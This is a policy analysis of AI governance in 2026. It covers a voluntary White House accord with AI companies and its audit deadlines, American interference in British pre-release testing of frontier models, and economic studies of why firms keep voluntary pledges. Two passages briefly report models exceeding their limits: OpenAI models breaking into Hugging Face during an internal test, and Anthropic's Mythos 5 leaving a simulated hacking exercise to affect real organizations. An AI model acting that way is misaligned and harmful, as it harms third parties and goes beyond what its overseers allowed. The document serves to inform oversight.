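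The company decides what "as intended" means, so it sets the standard for its own audit. If a company plans to review one in every thousand of its model's sessions for signs of hacking, an auditor could truthfully confirm that it does so without considering whether one in a thousand is enough. The accord requires the company to fix any problem an auditor finds, but the company can release the model in the meantime.

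### Who wrote it and who did not sign

Zuckerberg wrote the first draft. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, and discussed the idea with him, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg then talked to Huang, who helped gather support, and sent a draft to the other executives before they met Trump for lunch. Stan's article summarizes later reporting by Politico, in which two sources said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

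In 2023, by contrast, White House officials asked the companies for the promises. An accord that the industry proposed may depend less on who is president, since the companies presumably saw some advantage in it. It is also likely to contain only what they were willing to accept.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch. Neither company's reason is publicly known. Both train their own AI models and sell access to other companies' models, so the accord would have been relevant to them. Microsoft had agreed in May to let the US testing center examine its models, so a general objection to outside scrutiny is unlikely to be why it did not sign.

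### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the accord would be "morally binding". He did not define the phrase, but he praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and said they understood that they had to police themselves. These remarks make it fairly clear he meant that the companies owe it to the public to keep their word, but that the government will not force them to.

He also called the document "almost like a constitution", in remarks quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. But no court could enforce the accord as it would a constitution, and a president's signature does not turn a voluntary promise into law.

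Trump justified relying on the companies partly on practical grounds, saying that AI models are very complex and hard for outsiders to examine. This is true to some extent, but the accord's third promise assumes that outsiders can do useful work inside a company, and the testing center had already been examining frontier models for two years.

Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with people who misuse AI, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims. The commission would have an easier case under the accord than under the 2023 pledges, because whether a company has an outside auditor is a yes-or-no question.

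### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He announced it on October 4 as the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton led the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he has experience with a system in which companies pay outsiders to audit them.

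The three vice chairs are Emil Michael, who became the Pentagon's head of research in 2025; Scott Kupor, who took over the federal government's personnel office the same year; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in January 2025. Ferguson's appointment as vice chair links the Force to the commission, which Trump left off his list, though there is no sign that the commission plans to act on the accord.

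The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle rapid advances in AI. At the same meeting it commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and the control and accountability of models.

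No public account of the Force mentions a power to inspect a company, demand documents or punish a broken promise, and such powers would have to come from a statute. Its members still have the powers of their own offices. In June the Commerce Department used export rules against Anthropic, which showed how quickly an agency can use an existing power against an AI company. But so far the Force has worked by calling meetings and agreeing on dates.

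Counted from October 15, the 120 days end on February 12, 2027. It is unclear whether the Force will continue after that.

### The December and January deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. The companies and the Force agreed on some at a meeting on December 3, just over nine weeks after the signing. The White House published them that evening on one of its social media accounts. The table follows the list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

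| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

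In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed" to having standards in place by the end of January, but each will only "aim" to have its board committee meet by then. The standards are also internal, so each of the six companies could adopt a different minimum.

The deadlines are also in an odd order. A company must hire its auditor a month before it must have any standards for the auditor to check. The board committee may hold its first compliance review on or before the day the standards take effect, so it is unlikely to have a finished audit to read.

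As Stan noted, there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive the first report two years later and still meet every date on the list.

The accord also leaves open who may do the work. It calls for an "independent external auditor" or evaluator, which could mean an accounting firm, a security consultancy or a nonprofit research group, and these would look for very different things. There is no published test of independence, such as a limit on the auditor's other business with the company, and no licensing body for AI auditors that could set one. The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays for it. The auditor's task is also a little unclear. The accord calls for an assessment of the company's controls, while the December statement refers to an auditor who will "monitor model safety", which could take far more access than reviewing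 controls.

The companies have agreed to publish only the roadmap. The audit reports go to the board committee, and no account of the accord mentions a duty to release even a summary. Nobody has promised to publish the auditor's name, the minimum standards or the outcome of the board's review. Unless the companies or the White House volunteer this information, outsiders will have trouble telling in February whether the companies met the deadlines.

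Still, the dates improve on the original text and show that the administration followed up on the accord, at least in its first ten weeks. At the meeting, the Force and the companies also discussed weaknesses that AI companies had recently found in cryptography. They repeated the government's view that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

### The 2023 pledges and the accord compared

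| Subject | White House pledges of 2023 | White House accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies, the last of which joined in July 2024 | Six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| Subjects covered | Red-teaming, sharing information about risks, security of model weights, rewards for reporting flaws, labeling of AI-generated content, public reports, research on risks to society, beneficial uses | Monitoring of models' abilities and behavior, unintended hacking by models, internal checks, outside audits, board oversight |
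| Verification | Outsiders help to red-team models, but nobody checks whether companies keep the promises | An outside auditor or evaluator checks the company's controls and reports to a board committee |
| Deadlines | None | None in the text; five added in December for December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 |
| Duration | Until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force | No known end date; the companies say they will do this whether or not a law requires it |

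All six signatories except xAI had also made the 2023 pledges. Eleven of the 2023 signatories, including Amazon, Apple, IBM and Microsoft, did not sign the accord. Some of the eleven hardly build frontier models, so their absence matters less than it seems.

The most important omission is the promise to publish a report on every significant new model. Anyone could check whether a company had kept that promise, which is how critics in 2025 caught Google publishing late. Under the accord, reports stay inside the company. The accord also omits any promise to protect model weights from theft, which is surprising given its heavy emphasis on security. It also drops bug bounties, labeling, and research on discrimination.

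The companies' new commitments are mostly about how they organize themselves. In 2023 they promised to test models and invest in security, but didn't say who inside each company would be responsible. Each now has to have a team, an auditor and a committee of directors, and an employee who finds a problem should know where to report it. The accord also covers training as well as release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test in July, so checks that began only when a product was nearly ready would have come too late.

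The accord's clause on duration is stronger than the old one, which let companies argue that newer laws had already replaced their promises. The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, but that they were committed to them "regardless of whether this is required".

Published accounts of the accord do not mention the 2023 pledges, though Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies had already promised some of the accord's steps or were taking them in some form. Leaving out the earlier pledges made political sense for a president who had revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day. It also let the companies make new promises without accounting for their uneven record on the old ones. The 2023 pledges have not been formally replaced, so five companies are nominally subject to both sets.

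### A first step or a substitute for one

Supporters can first point out that Zuckerberg had six companies' signatures within about a week of the dinner, while Congress has been unable to agree on a law for frontier models in more than three years. A page of general principles will also not go out of date as quickly as an earlier House report on AI policy, which Johnson told reporters had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology.

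A second argument starts from the accord's opening statement that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Directors can order a company to delay a model or spend more on security, which the testing center has never been able to do. But directors also answer to shareholders, who profit when the company releases a model. The committees' independence will also vary. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who displease him.

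Two supporters of the accord, Zuckerberg and Amodei, called it a start. Zuckerberg told reporters that the whole industry could agree on it and that it aimed to give customers and the American public confidence in the technology, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasted this with the reaction of David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, who treated the matter as more or less settled because the companies were now "accepting responsibility".

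This disagreement is about whether the accord makes a law more or less likely. The accord refers to future laws but commits nobody to supporting one, and Trump rejected new restrictions on the day he signed it. Biden's officials also meant the 2023 pledges to lead to a law, but no law followed. Given that history, the accord could just as easily give officials a reason to put off a law, since they can say that the companies are already dealing with the problem.

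Critics mainly object that companies face no penalty for breaking their commitments. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" and warned that hacking incidents would have worse consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. Other critics thought the language too vague. Shri Narayanan, also of the University of Southern California, was more favorable. He thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, and noted that innovation includes work on making models safer.

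The critics seem right about enforcement, and the December dates did not change that. Their objection is weaker against the internal teams and board committees, which could do some good even if no outsider can force a company to set them up.

### What could last beyond this administration

Some parts of the accord will be fairly hard to undo once they are in place, and a change of president would not by itself end them. A safety team has a budget, a manager and staff who will resist its closure. An auditor will have a contract, probably for a year or more, and dropping the auditor after a critical report would look bad if it became known. A board committee has a written mandate that only the board can change.

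The committees may also create legal pressure that does not depend on the White House. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, shareholders can sue directors who ignore clear warnings of serious wrongdoing. A director who has received an auditor's written report will find it harder to claim ignorance. Such suits rarely succeed, and most concern failures to obey the law. Because the accord is not law, a suit is more plausible if the problem in the report is also illegal, such as a model that breaks into someone else's computers.

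Ordinary lawsuits add to this. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball reported. Lawyers for the victims of a future incident would want to see the audit reports and the board committee's minutes. This gives a company a reason to act on its auditors' findings, but it may also give the company a reason to prefer auditors who put little in writing.

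Other parts of the accord depend on the White House staying involved. The Force set the first deadlines, and there are none after January 31. If it stops meeting in February, or a new president dissolves it in 2029, nobody will be responsible for setting dates for the first audits, comparing the companies' standards or asking Microsoft and Amazon to join. The companies could continue their own regular meetings without the government, although rivals that meet to agree on standards must be careful not to break competition law.

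A later administration may also be reluctant to adopt the accord, because Trump signed it and it uses his preferred term for AI. The 2023 pledges were similarly tied to Biden. A Democratic president who wanted the same audits might well ask for them under a new name and on different terms. Companies with working teams and committees would find those changes easy to accept. A company that had hired an auditor only to meet a deadline could let the contract lapse without breaking any law or, as far as is known, having to tell anyone.

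## British testing of American models

Britain's arrangement for testing frontier models has outlasted two changes of prime minister, one of which also changed the governing party, but a request from the White House interrupted it in September 2026. American companies make most of the models that Britain's AI Security Institute tests, so its access depends on American as well as British politics.

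### The understanding at Bletchley Park

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. That November he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. On the second day, a group of governments including the United States but not China agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before and after release. Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute the same month.

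The only record of the understanding was a statement that Sunak issued as the summit's chair. It did not specify how early a company had to provide a model, what kind of access testers would get, or what would happen if they found a problem.

The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that companies wanted to know which tests the institute would run, how long they would take and how it would give feedback. In April, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not let the institute test a model before release, although Google DeepMind had partly done so. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. The statement was so vague that it is hard to say whether the companies were breaking a promise or still working out what they had agreed to.

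The dispute eased before Sunak left office. In June 2024 Anthropic let the AI Security Institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. That November the institute published an evaluation of an upgraded version, which it had conducted jointly with the US testing center.

Keir Starmer's government later signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. They are largely about using AI in public services and attracting investment, and none gives the institute a legal right to test anything. But Google DeepMind's promise of priority technical access gives officials a firmer written commitment than the Bletchley statement did.

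### A large budget and no legal powers

The institute is much better equipped than the US testing center. It has reported an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, and it had tested more than 30 models by December 2025. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and recruiting top technical staff at lower salaries than companies pay.

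The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organization within a government department. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on companies' goodwill. It also cannot fine a company or stop a release. The institute therefore has a reason to avoid annoying the companies it tests, but doing so gets harder as politicians demand tougher rules. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path between these pressures.

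### Labour's promise of binding rules

Labour won the election of July 2024 after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That month's King's Speech, which set out the government's planned laws, promised to seek "appropriate legislation" but included no AI bill. In November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. Two years later there is still no such law.

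American politics probably contributed to the delay. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had put off the bill partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration. That month Britain and the United States also both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.

Three days after the summit, Kyle changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security". In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do, and that its staff were not looking into freedom of speech. In a written statement to UK Parliament, he said the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". The AI Security Institute instead described a shift to "a clearer, more focused remit" in its review of 2025. Both accounts may be partly true, since bias and discrimination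 had never been central to its work. Companies kept sharing models with the institute after the change.

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. Kanishka Narayan remained AI minister and works in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. On September 23, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the House of Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This was much weaker than the manifesto's promise, though it did not rule out a law.

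### The White House request of September 2026

Britain had an earlier warning in June, when the Commerce Department's short-lived ban on foreign users cut it off from Anthropic's most capable models. Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*).

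The institute did get to test Mythos 5, with its hacking safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute set the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left the model's internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. The institute published a report on the incident on August 4 and no longer leaves internet access on by default.

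About a month later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out. Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The Cabinet Office replied only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies, including Anthropic. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra around the same time, so OpenAI was still sharing at least one of its most capable models.

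On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, run by Sean Cairncross, one of the officials who had reportedly told the US testing center to stop publishing.

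The official told Politico that the White House wanted American systems to be secure before partners received the models. A model that is very good at finding software flaws helps whoever has it first, and the government wanted time to fix its own systems. This is a reasonable argument for testing first, but a weaker one for keeping out a small team of allied scientists, who would usually work with the model remotely and never hold its weights. There was also some risk of theft or misuse. The August incident could have added to American worries about British testing, but it is not among the reported reasons.

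The official also gave a simpler reason, that the companies were American, and called the request "our policy with every new frontier model". The British test of Astra is hard to reconcile with that policy, unless American officials had already finished testing the model.

Anthropic's response to the request is fairly clear, but OpenAI's is much less clear. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed, and the case of Mythos 5.1 is consistent with that report, though nobody has published the date of the request. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took Politico's report to mean that the institute would not get these models either, but neither company had confirmed this by the time of publication.

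### The reversal, and what officials confirmed

On October 11 The Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. Butcher (2026) relays in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Narayan had lobbied privately and that the institute could again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to questions.

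Much of the episode is known only from unnamed sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June | Washington refuses Britain an exemption from the ban on foreign users | An unnamed source close to Trump, in The Telegraph |
| Early September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute | Anthropic's announcement that only US organizations had it; the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access |
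| By September 24 | The White House asks Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back | Two unnamed sources in Politico; an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
| By October 11 | The White House withdraws the request | The Telegraph's report |

Accounts also differ on whether the White House asked companies to stop sharing, as Politico reported, or "ordered" them to, as Butcher wrote. The difference matters legally because a company may refuse a request. No account of the September episode mentions a written order or a statute.

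If the Telegraph's report is correct, the companies are allowed to share models with Britain again but are not required to. It is unclear from the report whether American officials still expect to test each model first. In mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still wrote that the institute's way of working "has been under threat".

### How Washington can block British access

The institute can test a model only if the British government asks for it, the company agrees and the American government does not object to the company taking part. The memoranda cannot guarantee that last condition. The British government and Anthropic were both still interested in September. The British government was lobbying for access, and Anthropic said it was working with American officials to bring in more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible".

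The administration could interrupt the testing without a new law. After export controls worked in June, its informal requests carried more weight because the companies knew what might follow a refusal. OpenAI also agreed that month to limit the release of a new model, although Sam Altman told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration gained more influence when it began approving which organizations could join the companies' early-access programs. It calls participation voluntary, but sources told CNBC otherwise, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

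Britain has little to threaten in return. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company.

The interruption did not require an election or a change of leader in either country. The same American president had not interfered with British access for more than a year, and Burnham's government wanted the testing as much as Starmer's had. The memoranda were still in force, so checking only their status would not have revealed the interruption.

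### What a British law could change

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's rules on AI safety, including the lack of any legal power to access models. The committee, which has a Labour majority, warned that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release".

A statute could require any company that offers a frontier model in Britain to let the institute test it first, and could set how much time and what kind of access the testers get. Companies could no longer refuse, and a new prime minister would have to ask Parliament to repeal the requirement. If such a law had existed in September, a company that wanted to share its model could have answered the White House's request by saying that British law required it to share.

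But a British statute could not override an American export ban. Breaking American export law can be a crime, so a company facing contradictory orders would probably obey the American one and keep the model out of Britain. The committee noted that most of the leading models are developed by firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A duty tied to sales in Britain would also not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organizations. And a strict law might lead companies to release models later in Britain than elsewhere.

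Burnham's ministers have not settled on such a law. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. Butcher reported that Narayan planned to amend a cybersecurity bill so that operators of critical infrastructure would have to report more AI-related breaches. The amendment may be useful, but it would not improve access to models. A bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, but bills from individual members rarely pass without the government's support.

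### What an agreement with Washington could change

Only an agreement with the United States can deal directly with an American veto. The two governments signed a memorandum on joint testing in April 2024, under Biden and Sunak, but it was not binding and evidently did not prevent the request. Britain also has partnerships with institutes elsewhere, such as the one described in DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026). These help the institutes share methods and research, but Australia cannot grant access to an American company's model.

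A more useful reciprocal agreement would settle the order of testing, which was the stated problem in September. For example, American officials might test each model first, then have to let the company give it to Britain a fixed number of days before release. In return, Britain could share its results, which would help the much smaller American center a good deal. A president could still ignore the agreement if it were only another memorandum, but ignoring a specific deadline would be more obvious than making a quiet request to two companies.

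A treaty would be stronger. In 2007 Britain and the United States signed one that lets approved organizations trade certain military equipment without individual American export licenses. It took almost five years to come into force, because the Senate has to approve treaties by a two-thirds majority. A similar treaty on AI testing could exempt the institute from American export controls. It would bind later presidents while it remained in force, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. It would also probably include an exception for national security. A treaty that only lifted American restrictions would leave companies free to refuse testing, so Britain would still need its own statute to gain a right to test.

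Burnham is seeking a broader deal. On November 30 he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted it in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of major economies, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes the deal's core principle as humans always keeping control of AI systems. G20 declarations are not legally binding, and they need the agreement of every member, including the United States and China. A declaration on human control could pass without specifying who may test a model before its release.

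## Why companies keep or drop a promise when the government changes

Companies often do what a government asks even when no law requires it, as Anthropic apparently did when the White House wanted new models kept from British testers. Economists have studied this behavior since the 1990s, mostly among polluters. Their usual explanation is that a company agrees because it expects something worse if it refuses. If so, an election that makes regulation less likely should also weaken companies' promises.

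### The threat of regulation

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modeled the bargain between a regulator and a company when the alternative is a law that may or may not pass. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, use a more general version. If the company has made no improvements of its own beforehand, its side of the bargain comes down to one condition:

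V ≤ p × R

- V is what it costs the company to keep its promise.
- p is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the government will regulate if the company refuses.
- R is what it would cost the company to comply with that regulation.

The government has its own reasons to agree. The improvement is smaller than a law would bring, but it is certain, and the government avoids the trouble of passing a law.

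Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law on frontier models would cost an AI company $200 million a year in testing, security and delayed releases. Before an election, the company thinks there is a 60 percent chance of such a law if it refuses to cooperate. After a candidate who opposes regulation wins, the company lowers its estimate to 10 percent.

Before: 0.6 × $200 million = $120 million

After: 0.1 × $200 million = $20 million

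The highest cost the company will accept falls by five-sixths. If its voluntary safety program costs $50 million a year, the program was worth keeping before the election but no longer is. The company may still keep parts of it, such as lending a model to government testers for a week, which might cost $2 million, well within the new limit. An election of this kind should therefore put the most expensive promises at risk first.

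The condition assumes that one company's promise determines whether the government regulates. With several companies, each can hope that the others' good behavior will prevent regulation. If one company's refusal would raise the chance of a law by only 5 percentage points, avoiding that increase is worth just $10 million a year to the company. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, found that such free-riding can make an agreement less likely.

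They also found that a greater threat generally leads companies to do more. In *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, Lyon and Maxwell (2004) showed that this isn't always true. In their model, a group decides whether to pay for a campaign for a new law, and the industry can voluntarily do just enough that the campaign isn't worth the money. The table applies their formula to a campaign that would cost the group a tenth of what it would gain from the law.

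| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Share of the law's requirements the industry must meet to prevent a campaign | Cost of meeting it, as a share of the law's full cost | Expected cost of doing nothing, as a share of the law's full cost | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 20% | 4% | 12.5% | Acts voluntarily |
| 50% | 80% | 64% | 50% | Nothing |
| 90% | 89% | 79% | 90% | Acts voluntarily |

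In this example, a small voluntary step is enough to prevent a campaign when the threat is 12.5 percent. When the threat is 50 percent, the industry would have to do so much to prevent a campaign that it prefers to risk one. Voluntary action would therefore increase if the threat fell from 50 to 12.5 percent. Below 10 percent, the group would never campaign and the industry would do nothing.

### What companies gain from being tested

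A company may also benefit from cooperating, whether or not it fears a law. Adding these private benefits as a further term, B, extends the original condition:

V ≤ p × R + B

*Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety* (Segerson, 1998) includes several such benefits in a similar model, including higher sales, public goodwill, subsidies and smaller losses from accidents. In its formula, the part of B that comes from avoiding accidents can grow as the threat of regulation falls, because a law would have prevented many of the same accidents anyway.

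If B is worth $40 million a year to the company in the example, the highest cost it will accept falls from $160 million to $60 million after the election. The company therefore keeps the $50 million program, although the threat of regulation alone would no longer justify it.

AI companies have been fairly open about the benefits they want. In March 2025, less than two months after Trump took office, OpenAI (2025) proposed a "purely voluntary" testing partnership to the White House. The Commerce Department would run it, perhaps through a redesigned version of the testing center. In return for letting the government study their models, companies would get:

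- classified intelligence about threats such as foreign espionage, and tools to deal with them;
- a single "front door" to the government's security and economic experts;
- an easier route to government contracts, including national security work;
- strong protection for any information they shared;
- protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models.

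A company cannot easily buy most of these benefits elsewhere. For example, only the government can give company staff the security clearances needed to see classified intelligence. Government testers also provide expert security work at no charge, as when they found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI fixed within a day.

OpenAI proposed voluntary access to models in exchange for relief from state rules, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025). A new federal law looked unlikely at the time, so fear of Congress does not explain the offer very well. OpenAI was more worried about the states, where it counted 781 AI-related bills that year. Google also wanted federal law to preempt state rules, according to TechTarget, which quoted the company's complaint about a "chaotic patchwork" of them.

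The White House could not deliver all of this, because preemption would take an act of Congress, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. The hope of preemption is also a fragile reason to cooperate. Companies will have less reason to volunteer for testing if Congress either overrides state laws without asking for testing in return or clearly refuses to override them.

A new government can also change other parts of B by cutting the testers' budget, restricting clearances or giving contracts to a rival. A company's reputation with its customers and the savings from avoiding accidents depend less on who is president.

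### Twenty carmakers and automatic brakes

A promise by the car industry outlasted two changes of president. In March 2016, under Barack Obama, 20 carmakers with more than 99 percent of the American market agreed to make automatic emergency braking standard on virtually all new cars by September 2022 (IIHS, 2016). The system applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, arranged the pledge with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency.

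The carmakers had a clear test to meet. In trials at 12 and 25 miles per hour, the automatic braking system had to slow the car by at least 10 miles per hour in one trial or by at least 5 in both, according to Automotive Fleet's *Automakers Fulfill Autobrake Pledge for Light-Duty Vehicles*. Each company also sent the government an annual report that was made public, according to FenderBender's *NHTSA releases update on AEB commitment* (2019).

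Audi had fitted automatic emergency braking to 73 percent of its 2017 vehicles, Ford to 2 percent and Porsche to none, according to NHTSA. The share of vehicles with the system rose throughout Trump's first term, although he had promised to cut regulation. NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking* put it at about half of the 20 companies' vehicles in the year to August 2018. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* reported that ten carmakers had met the target by December 2020. The last five, General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Kia, Maserati and Porsche, met it under Biden, in the year to August 2023, when each fitted the system to more than 95 percent of its vehicles, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

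If Trump's election made a binding rule less likely, we would expect the slower companies to give up, judging by the threat term alone. They did not, which suggests that V was low or B was high, and there is some evidence for both. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the Associated Press that the standard was too low to save many lives, if any (*Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022*, 2016). Carmakers could also advertise the brakes and include them in the price of the car.

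The threat of regulation also remained, as Congress ordered NHTSA in November 2021 to write a binding rule on automatic braking. Stellantis, the parent company of Chrysler, had automatic braking on 43 percent of its vehicles in 2021 and on more than 95 percent in the year to August 2022, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). The new law may have encouraged Stellantis, but the pledge's approaching deadline would have done so too.

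Even an easy promise can be useful if it takes effect sooner than a law would. NHTSA (2016) expected the pledge to make the brakes standard three years earlier than regulation could. IIHS estimated that this would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

The American chemical industry made its promises in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion had turned against the whole industry, including companies with good records. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required every member to join Responsible Care, a program with six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

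King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members then reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 factories, owned by about 1,500 companies, reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol.

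The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members. After allowing for size and other differences, King and Lenox found that non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points once the program began, while members' rate rose by about 2 points. Members also improved more slowly on a second measure, which compared companies of similar size in the same line of business. That gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying that the program had made its members worse, but more confident that it had not made them better.

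The program also attracted companies that polluted more than others in their sector. King and Lenox suggested that membership gave such companies a "smoke screen", because outsiders could not easily tell a diligent member from a careless one. Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress, with no checks from outside the industry. The association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

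No election threatened Responsible Care, even though Bill Clinton replaced George H. W. Bush during the period. A company that could join without changing its behavior would give up almost nothing by staying, so V would be close to zero whoever was president. For the same reason, an AI pledge that nobody checks could last through several administrations.

The program later became stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that a new management system had replaced the old codes and members now had to follow a security program with outside verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, an account of King's research, cites a federal report that credited the study with helping the program improve.

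### Why one promise worked better than the other

| Subject | Automatic braking pledge | Responsible Care, 1990 to 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurability | A braking test, and a share of vehicles that must pass it | Management practices, with no required cut in emissions |
| Public reporting | Yearly figures for each carmaker | Self-assessments that went to the trade association |
| Cost | Equipment that carmakers could include in the price of a car | Varied widely, because each company set its own targets |
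| Sanctions | No fines for missing the target | Expulsion was possible, but the association never used it |

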